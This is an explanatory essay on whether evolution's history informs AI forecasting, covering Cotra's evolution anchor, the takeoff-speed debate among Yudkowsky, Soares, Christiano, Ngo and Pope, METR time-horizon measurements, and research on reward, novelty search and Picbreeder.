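Here *E* is evolution's total computation, and *f* is the share of it that went into producing intelligence, which is the part engineers would have to repeat. *p* is the chance that one such run succeeds. Dividing by *p* gives the average computation needed for one success, since a process that works one time in ten takes ten attempts on average.

With Cotra's 10⁴¹ for *E* and invented values for the rest, the cost could go either way:

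| Origin of general intelligence | *f* | *p* | Cost in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of selection, likely to evolve | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Side effect, likely to evolve | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Side effect, very unlikely to evolve | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 10⁴⁴ |

If intelligence was a side effect that would usually evolve, engineers need 100,000 times less search than in the first case. But if it depended on a rare coincidence, most reruns of evolution would fail, and succeeding would take a thousand times more search than evolution's whole history. Nobody knows *p*, the chance that a rerun would produce intelligence, because people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved however unlikely that was. Cotra's anchor leaves *p* out, which amounts to assuming it is 1.

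Engineers may have better odds of producing human-level intelligence than evolution did, depending on why it was unlikely to evolve. If selection favours it only under rare conditions, engineers could have a much higher chance of success because they can select for intelligence directly. If instead workable designs are rare and no series of small improvements leads to them, aiming at intelligence would help much less, since tests would show no progress until a candidate was almost there. Both explanations are consistent with the view that intelligence evolved as a side effect.

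The reduction in *f* also depends on what intelligence was a side effect of. If the brain grew because of a genetic link with fertility, engineers can ignore fertility. But if general intelligence emerged from memory, vision, self-control and social skill, each of which selection favoured for its own function, engineers may need some equivalent of all of them. The selection that produced those abilities then counts towards *f*, and the reduction is much smaller. The animal evidence better supports this second kind of side effect, so the most optimistic values of *f* are probably too low.

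### The largest training runs

In mid-2026, the research group Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 500 times what a human brain does by age 32, on Cotra's estimate, but only as much as all animals' nervous systems do in 50 seconds. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger than the Grok 4 run.

Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them. The largest data centre in 2025 could do more than 20 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and Colossus 2 was likely to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026 (Lee, 2025). But even a run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would fall short of the evolution anchor by a factor of 200 billion. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since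 2020. At that rate, training runs would take another 20 years to reach 10⁴¹ operations, and spending is unlikely to keep rising that fast for so long.

Developers have used this small fraction of evolution's computation to produce systems with very broad abilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra describes AI agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) from precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months. The evaluation group METR estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take people more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and newer models are stronger.

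No animal could do this after 50 seconds of evolution, and after 600 million years only our lineage can. So engineers have needed vastly less computation than evolution did to produce a wide range of useful abilities. One likely reason is that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates which way to change each of a network's adjustable numbers to reduce its errors. The only feedback in natural selection is how many offspring each whole animal leaves.

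But the comparison favors engineers in two ways. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the results of human evolution and thousands of years of culture, which the 5 × 10²⁶ operations exclude. The figure also covers only one successful run, while the evolution anchor includes every animal that died without descendants. A fair total would add the experiments and failed designs that came before Grok 4. Even if these used a thousand times as much computation as the final run, the total would still be hundreds of billions of times smaller than evolution's. The help from human text is harder to quantify.

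### Search in which a model proposes the mutations

Engineers also use an improved version of evolution's method. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a computer program. The system runs and scores each new version automatically and keeps the best ones, which the model uses as starting points for further changes. This is variation and selection, but the variation is not blind, because the model has learned from a huge amount of code which changes tend to work. It therefore wastes fewer attempts on changes that break the program, the equivalent of lethal mutations.

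AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which had been known since 1969. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of proposals per problem, while FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, needed millions.

Informed guesses take more computation than random ones, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one random change in a million is useful but one in a hundred of the model's proposals is. The guided search then needs 10,000 times fewer tests, but it has to run the model for each one. It uses less computation overall only if making a proposal takes less than about 10,000 times as much computation as testing it. Guided search therefore needs far less computation if testing a candidate means running a brain for a lifetime, but random changes may need less if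 the candidate is a program that takes a microsecond to check.

AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic score. Multiplications are easy to count, but scoring general intelligence raises the same difficulty as Legg's proposal. The system starts with a language model that is already quite capable, so its success shows that intelligence makes further search more efficient, not that the first general intelligence was easy to find. Still, developers can use the same method on AI itself. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one component of training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

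### How the forecasts changed

Cotra's 2020 model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052. In 2022, Cotra moved the date to about 2040, partly because Cotra now thought AI that automates AI research would be enough to transform the world.

The 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the model's error to one input. Based largely on a study of image classifiers, Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Efficiency instead roughly tripled each year. Combined with growth in computing power, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, or about 140,000-fold over five years instead of 600-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the new figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date for AGI moved to 2030.

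Cotra has kept revising in the same direction. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. Cotra then raised the year-end prediction to over 100 hours and gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year.

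Other forecasts have moved earlier too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

The evolution anchor had little to do with any of these changes. According to the blog post, the model's dates barely move if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days. Cotra had included evolution's computation as a cautious upper estimate and given it a weight of just 10%. Proof that general intelligence was a side effect would have made that estimate less relevant but would hardly have changed the forecast.

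## The dispute over whether the human jump in ability predicts an AI jump

Humans and chimpanzees split about 6 million years ago, which is only 1% of the time since the first neurons appeared. Humans now have farms, vaccines and spacecraft, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. Some forecasters infer that AI could make a similar leap in ability, meaning mainly the capacity for science and technology. AI systems might improve modestly for years and then, after some small change, become vastly more capable in a short time.

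Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known defenders of the view that the human jump in ability predicts a similar jump in AI. They point out that a human brain is roughly an enlarged ape brain, so modest biological changes seem to have had enormous effects on our ancestors' abilities. Soares calls the AI version a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly start to work across many subjects. If they are right, steady progress so far gives little assurance that progress will stay steady next year.

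Comparing humans with chimpanzees makes the jump in ability look more sudden than it was, because every species in between is extinct. *H. erectus* would have looked like a halfway stage. But the 6 million years since the two lineages split is still a short time by evolutionary standards, and nearly all of our technology is less than 10,000 years old.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano doesn't think the human case is much evidence about AI. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that progress will probably be continuous, because a slightly worse version of a system is easier to build, so someone will usually build it first. Continuous progress could still be very fast. In Christiano's "slow" scenario, the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. At 3% growth, a doubling takes more than 23 years.

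The part of the argument about chimpanzees, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), runs as follows:

1. Selection in chimpanzees was hardly acting on the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things but brought them little benefit at the time.
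2. As an animal and its surroundings change, different skills start to raise fitness. Selection on an ability can therefore begin quite suddenly.
3. An optimising process tends to improve its own objective steadily, but anything else can change abruptly.
4. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness throughout.
5. So AI is likely to become useful gradually, even though human technology took off abruptly.

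The second step could work without any large mutation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that selection on other traits raises technological ability by 0.00001 standard deviations per generation as a side effect. An improvement of 5 standard deviations then takes 500,000 generations. Now suppose that conditions change and technological ability itself starts to raise fitness, with a selection differential of 0.001 and a heritability of 0.5. The ability then improves by 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 standard deviations per generation, which is 50 times faster, so the next 5 standard deviations take only 10,000 generations. A breeder who had selected equally strongly for technological ability from the beginning would have seen the faster rate throughout.

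One could object that selection was always for fitness, and that humans have been extremely successful by that standard. Christiano answers that optimising individual fitness is quite different from helping a species dominate the planet. Selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a skill for its value to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain much less from passing on knowledge than their group does.

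### Ngo's two questions

According to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*, Ngo gave Christiano's argument that name and divided it into two questions. The first is whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo put the probability of a yes at roughly 50% for the first and 30% for the second. If the argument required a yes to both and the two were independent, it would have only a 15% chance of being right. However, Ngo doesn't multiply the probabilities, and the second question sets a very high standard.

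On the first question, Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture and estimates the probability that each is the most important.

The first, at 40%, is that cultural skills aren't very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) rounds of copying. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 rounds to 20, and raising it to 99% gives 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more useful. Culture may also be more useful in larger groups.

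The second explanation, at 45%, is that selection doesn't directly favour cultural skills even where they would be useful. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, speakers can lie, and listeners may never reciprocate. This explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Ngo has some doubt about it because altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, probably by starting among relatives. But Ngo finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

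The third, at 15%, is that cultural skills are too complex to evolve until other skills are in place. Parrots can pronounce words but have nothing like a language of their own. Human infants learn language so well that the ability may depend on a lot of earlier selection for general thinking. If so, AI systems might also acquire important skills quickly once they have the prerequisites.

The first and third explanations, which have a combined probability of 55%, would make a jump in AI more likely even if developers aimed at usefulness all along. If engineers had bred chimpanzees for culture, they would have seen poor returns for a long time and then much better ones.

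### What developers might overlook

Ngo's second question is whether engineers would do better than natural selection. Most AI researchers lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* in 1969, and the method took decades to become dominant. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

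Sudden jumps have been rare in other technologies, which suggests that overlooked ideas seldom cause them. Ngo replies that AI differs because engineers design only the broad outline of a neural network, and training determines the rest.

First, the effect of a new idea may depend on how much computing power is available. Suppose an idea adds 50 units to a system's performance. This is a large gain when computing power alone provides 100 units, but a trivial one when it provides 10,000. An idea that triples performance instead adds 200 units in the first case and 20,000 in the second, so ideas of this kind cause bigger jumps the later anyone finds them. Ngo suspected, without much confidence, that AI had moved towards a situation where new ideas multiply performance.

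Second, developers don't understand in detail how their networks work, so they are more likely to miss an important idea. Third, they may know what they want but be unable to specify it in training. They might train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to other work, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3. Usefulness would then be a side effect of training, much as technological ability was a side effect of early selection, and could improve just as unevenly.

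A comment on Ngo's post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, objects that the answer to the second question reveals little about the speed of AI progress. The comment argues that the important difference is that natural selection is short-sighted and the benefits of culture are long-term, while people can deliberately work towards those benefits. This seems right as a defence of Christiano, because developers only have to find enough of the simple improvements early enough that no remaining one could cause a huge leap.

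Ngo judged the argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". People can also make up for an AI system's weaknesses, whereas an animal has to do everything needed for survival by itself. AI could therefore gradually become economically useful even if some of its abilities appeared suddenly.

### How late the target has to be

Christiano's reply requires only that selection didn't act strongly on technological and cultural ability until late in human evolution. Selection could have favoured memory, planning and flexible foraging for tens of millions of years before that, so the reply doesn't depend on general intelligence having been a side effect throughout.

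This weaker claim is much easier to defend. Much of the brain's growth came before clear signs of accumulating culture, so a late change in what selection favoured is quite plausible. Even the view that intelligence evolved for foraging is compatible with this claim. It would be hard to defend if selection had strongly favoured copying and toolmaking in apes for a very long time with little result. Larger-brained primates tend to learn more from each other, which suggests some early selection on culture, but nobody knows how strong it was.

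However, AI progress won't necessarily be smooth just because selection began targeting culture late. The delay may have occurred because selection favors only immediate advantages, in which case engineers who aimed at culture could have made steady progress from the start. Or culture may have been useless until apes had better memories and larger groups, in which case engineers would have faced the same threshold. Both histories would leave similar tools and skulls, so that evidence can't settle whether engineers should expect a jump.

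### Culture as the cause of the leap

Farming began only about 10,000 years ago and modern science a few centuries ago. Brains haven't grown much in that time, so biological change can't explain most of the recent progress. People accumulated knowledge and taught it to their children.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the human jump in ability entirely to cultural transmission. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, so the next generation inherits little beyond genes. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

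The exact figure means little, because it is based on counting an adjustment in one brain and a generation of selection as equal amounts of learning. But the gap is so large that the argument would hold even if the figure were far off.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable untapped source of progress. They spend most of their computation on training one large network directly, rather than creating millions of learners, letting each one learn for a lifetime and then deleting everything except the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses several times as much computation as the last. If every model uses five times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …, or a quarter of what the new one uses. Even reusing all of that computation perfectly would help only a little.

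Pope still thinks progress could become very fast in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also look for new training data that give them useful abilities, for example by running biology experiments. Pope expects both to produce a smaller leap than culture did in humans.

In a response published later in 2023, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that these two exceptions are much of what people who fear a sharp left turn are worried about, and that it would be little comfort if the leap had a different cause from the human one. This is a good point about the danger, but it does not refute Pope's narrower conclusion. If AI research by AI causes a leap, the best evidence about its size will come from AI research rather than from comparisons between humans and chimpanzees.

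Pope's account also leaves open why culture took off in humans. Other animals learn from each other, and chimpanzees depend on it, but general reasoning and rapidly accumulating culture seem to have appeared together. Perhaps a small improvement in individual minds made culture possible, in which case Pope has explained the size of the leap but not its cause. AI may also lack some of what culture provides. A model that works out something useful during a task usually can't pass it on to other copies unless someone saves it or trains on it. Developers who solved this problem could gain a new source of progress, though probably far less than a factor of 100,000, since models already learn from most of what people have written down.

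### What each side would have predicted

None of these writers gave a numerical forecast for 2026 on the basis of chimpanzees, but their arguments imply different patterns:

| View | Expected pattern in AI progress |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Possibly years of modest progress, then a short period in which abilities improve enormously in many subjects |
| Christiano | Steady or gradually accelerating progress on whatever developers optimise, with possible jumps elsewhere |
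| Ngo | Occasional jumps when developers find an overlooked idea or a system gains the last prerequisite for a skill |
| Pope | Steady progress as training grows, then a sharp upward bend when AI does more AI research than people |

METR has the most useful long-running measurements, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

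Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, horizons would multiply by about 3.6, 7 and 17 each year. But the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. With the previous set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

In 2025, developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This could have produced a jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without any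 very large jumps.

This is what Christiano would have expected, since developers work hard on coding. But it's only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who can say that the leap hasn't happened yet. Hominin brain sizes also rose fairly steadily, and a chart of them wouldn't have shown when technology was about to take off.

The scale used to measure AI ability can hide or create a jump. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the older tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already near that limit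 in February 2026.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If developers can't optimise judgment directly, Christiano's argument gives no assurance that it will improve smoothly.

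### The advance in mathematics

AI progress in mathematics looks more like a leap. Within a few years, AI systems went from making mistakes in school arithmetic to proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Most people can't prove such conjectures, and chimpanzees can't do either kind of mathematics.

However, developers were trying to make systems better at mathematics. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, which works well there because a computer can check the answers. Systems also passed through intermediate stages, such as school and competition problems, as Christiano would have predicted.

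An open problem is also a poor measure of whether progress is smooth, because a system either solves it or doesn't. Suppose a system must get all 200 steps of a proof right. At 95% reliability per step, it succeeds about once in 28,000 attempts (0.95²⁰⁰). At 99%, it succeeds 13% of the time, and at 99.9%, 82%. Gradual improvement in reliability per step thus takes the system from almost always failing to usually succeeding. This helps Christiano explain the pattern, but it also supports part of the case for abrupt progress. If the most important results also depend on getting many steps right, gradual improvement in reliability could still produce sudden changes in what a system can achieve.

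### Acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest sign of a change in the pace of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

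Part of this estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

A single jump could produce the same average rate of progress as faster steady progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos, a larger model first announced in April 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out because they kept improving at a faster rate after Mythos. A forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redrew the trend and found that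 a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well.

Even if there was a jump in AI ability, it equaled months of ordinary progress, while the human jump equaled millions of years of ordinary evolution. The AI jump also coincided with a larger model, so it isn't a clear case of a small design change having a huge effect.

The acceleration fits Pope's first exception best. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of it and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. By a rough calculation, if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is responsible for about 40% of current progress. That is just short of the point where Pope expected a sharp bend. METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early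 signs of such contributions.

Many forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up by now. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year if the acceleration compounds. That transition would be extremely fast, but it could happen without any break in the trend. Christiano could then be right that progress is continuous, and Yudkowsky and Soares could also be right that people would have little time to react.

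Progress on everyday work looks much slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured at Google for the same models. The horizons measured at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. Some of the work may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. But if Naam is right, even the acceleration that METR measured overstates how fast AI is becoming useful, which is what Christiano's argument was about.

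## The dispute over whether pursuing an objective can be relied on to yield general intelligence

Christiano's argument depends on developers being able to improve whatever they optimise for. Evolution gives some reason to doubt this. Natural selection acted on an enormous number of lineages for hundreds of millions of years, and as far as anyone knows only one of them became able to do science. If general intelligence was a side effect even in that lineage, strong optimisation doesn't ensure it. Developers could keep expanding training and end up with systems that are very good at what the training rewards but unable to handle anything new.

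General intelligence here means flexible problem-solving, including on unfamiliar problems. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, so its history mainly shows that optimising for something other than general intelligence can go on for a very long time without producing it. The implications for developers who optimise directly for general intelligence are less clear. AI researchers disagree about both cases.

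### Is reward enough?

The boldest reply to the sceptic comes from reinforcement learning, where the feedback is a number called a reward and the system, or agent, learns to make its total reward as large as possible. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that this one objective could produce general intelligence. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The natural world is so complicated that succeeding in it takes many abilities.
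2. Any behaviour that earns the most reward possible in such a world must therefore include those abilities.
3. So designers don't need separate goals for vision, memory, language and so on.
4. An agent that is good enough at learning by trial and error will acquire all of them in pursuit of its reward.

A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools and eventually start a company to collect pebbles. They treat evolution as another example, with reproductive success as the reward.

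The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. It worked out openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems. But these are all abilities at Go, and the same method produced a different set when applied to chess.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair. The second step is nearly true by definition, since whatever behaviour earns the most reward must include the abilities needed to earn it. The fourth step is the one that matters for forecasting, but Silver and colleagues only conjecture it. They do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and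 they accept that learning fails in some environments.

Pursuing an objective does not always produce the intelligence needed to achieve it fully. A squirrel that truly minimised hunger, for example, would plant orchards and build a nut harvester. Selection has not made squirrels capable of such engineering, because it improved them only as far as small changes helped them leave more offspring than other squirrels.

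The main published reply attacks a different point. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to compressing everything an agent cares about into a single number. Suppose a delivery robot can choose among three plans. A cautious plan scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a reckless one scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted sum, with weight *w* on safety and 1 − *w* on speed, the plans earn

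10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4

At least one of the first two numbers is always 5 or more, so no weights make the robot pick the balanced plan, although many people would prefer it. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would make the robot pick it, so this example counts against weighted sums but not against every single-number reward. Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent some preferences, such as a rule that the slightest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed.

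Their objection about new tasks is more directly relevant to generality. An agent that has only ever seen one reward has no basis for changing its behaviour when the reward changes, whereas one that tracks several rewards separately can learn about all of them at once and switch quickly.

Animals do seem to have many separate rewards. Hunger, thirst, pain and social contact each motivate them, and they sense salt in the mouth, the gut and the blood. Taste lets an animal immediately detect nutrients whose benefits arrive much later. Yet Vamplew and colleagues also describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness, so in their own account a single objective produced animals with many rewards. They think engineers would do better to write the separate rewards themselves. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't refute the claim that a single objective can lead to general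 intelligence, or settle how often it would.

Two of the original four researchers, Silver and Sutton, have since restated their position more cautiously. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they say only that a single reward, optimised very effectively, "may be sufficient" for broadly capable intelligence. They acknowledge that agents trained by reward mastered Go, poker and StarCraft II but never progressed from closed games to open-ended real problems. Developers turned to human text because it gave them breadth.

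Silver and Sutton now want to combine that breadth with learning from experience. Rewards would come from measurable results in the world rather than a person's opinion of a proposed action, because people can't reward ideas they fail to appreciate. For a user who wants help with fitness, a neural network might turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, which the user's later feedback could adjust. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

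This proposal is more practical but gives less support to the original thesis, because a system that starts from human proofs or text has already received much of its generality from people. Its later success can't show that reward alone would have produced that generality.

### Reaching a goal by not aiming at it

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley are sceptical for a different reason. They think aiming at an ambitious goal can prevent a search from reaching it. For example, someone whose fingers are stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them together to get free, but a score based on how far apart the fingers are would penalise that move.

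Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. They evolved small neural networks to control the robots, using three versions of the search. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the shorter the straight-line distance from its finishing point to the exit. In the second version, novelty search, a robot scored higher the further it finished from where other robots, present and past, had finished, regardless of where the exit was. The third version chose parents at random.

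| Maze | Goal-directed search | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit. Goal-directed search kept producing robots that ended up in them, and it did no better than chance, because the route to the exit first led away from it. Novelty search explored the dead ends and then moved on. In the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as goal-directed search.

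One could object that straight-line distance was a poor score, because walking distance along the corridors would have led robots directly to the exit. But a designer has to know the route already to calculate walking distance, and nobody knows which steps lead to general intelligence.

The last row of the table is a bigger problem for novelty search. With the outer walls gone, robots could wander off into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search had worked in the enclosed maze because the walls left few new places to go except further along the route. How behaviour was described mattered less. Even when Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at 200 moments instead of only its final position, which gave robots vastly more ways to differ, the search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before.

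Novelty search also did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Its best walkers averaged 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected for distance. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It doesn't tend to refine a solution after finding one, and they suggest using an objective for that stage.

They suggest that natural evolution is partly a passive search for novelty, in which any organism that reproduces can continue its line and new ways of living offer an escape from competition. They admit there is no evidence that evolution explicitly seeks novelty. Comparing evolution to a novelty search also understates competition within a species, since fitness is relative. Still, the idea offers an explanation for why evolution reached human intelligence without aiming at it.

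### The skull that nobody could breed twice

Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's research group, provides a second test. Visitors pick the images they like from a computer-generated set and get a new set of variations on them. They can publish the results for others to breed further. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, more than 1,000 users had bred almost 10,000 images after seven years. The images begin as simple abstract patterns, but some come to look strikingly like cars, butterflies or faces.

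In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley took six of these images and tried to evolve them again with the same software. They replaced the human users with a program that favoured whichever images looked most like the target. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations it took on Picbreeder | Successful runs when it was the goal |
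|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

Picbreeder shows 15 images per generation, so the 74 generations that led to the skull involved only about 1,100 images. Each attempt to breed the skull deliberately went through 4.5 million images (150 × 30,000) and failed. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a program searching for skulls discards such images. A more accurate measure of resemblance would only have led the program to discard them sooner.

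The networks that did reproduce the crescent had 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original. Woolley and Stanley think the program had patched the image together piece by piece, which would make it harder to develop further.

The failures show convincingly that resemblance to a distant goal can be a very poor guide to reaching it. They are weaker evidence that abandoning goals is a good way to get a particular result. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target after it appeared, and they accept that even a person who set out to breed one from scratch would almost certainly fail. Picbreeder reliably produces interesting images, but nobody can predict which ones.

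A developer who wants AGI is in a slightly better position than someone who wants to reproduce Picbreeder's exact skull image, since many different designs would count as generally intelligent. But the developer still needs to find one of them. Picbreeder's search had no overall goal, but it was guided by the choices of people who already knew what faces and butterflies look like.

A later experiment, *Picbreeder-VLM*, uses an AI model in place of the people whose taste guided the original. In each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 looks at grids of images and chooses which to breed over 20 generations, then publishes its result to a shared archive that later sessions start from. The model did, however, learn from human data what people find meaningful.

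The case for open-ended AI has grown out of this kind of work. In a 2024 position paper, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind called a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from, and argued that any superhuman AI would need this property. The second condition excludes endless meaningless variety, which would teach the observer nothing. It also restores a standard for judging results, though a much looser one than resemblance to a fixed target.

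### Environments that reward generality

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Richard Ngo emphasises the role of the training environment. He asks how much better a generally intelligent system would do in a given environment than a narrow one, and whether training can reach such a system through small changes that each improve the score. According to the "easy paths hypothesis", many environments give general intelligence a large advantage and let training reach it in this way. According to the "hard paths hypothesis", such environments are rare, and in most environments training gets stuck on narrow skills.

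The distinction explains how reward could be enough to produce general intelligence in principle but fail to do so in practice. The best possible pebble collector might have a general mind, but every small step available to the learner might only make it a slightly better narrow collector.

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. Researchers expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, and each time they got a program that could play only one game. Neural networks learn what the feedback rewards, and large ones can memorise the answers even when the feedback is random. No score on a fixed set of tasks directly rewards doing well on tasks outside that set.

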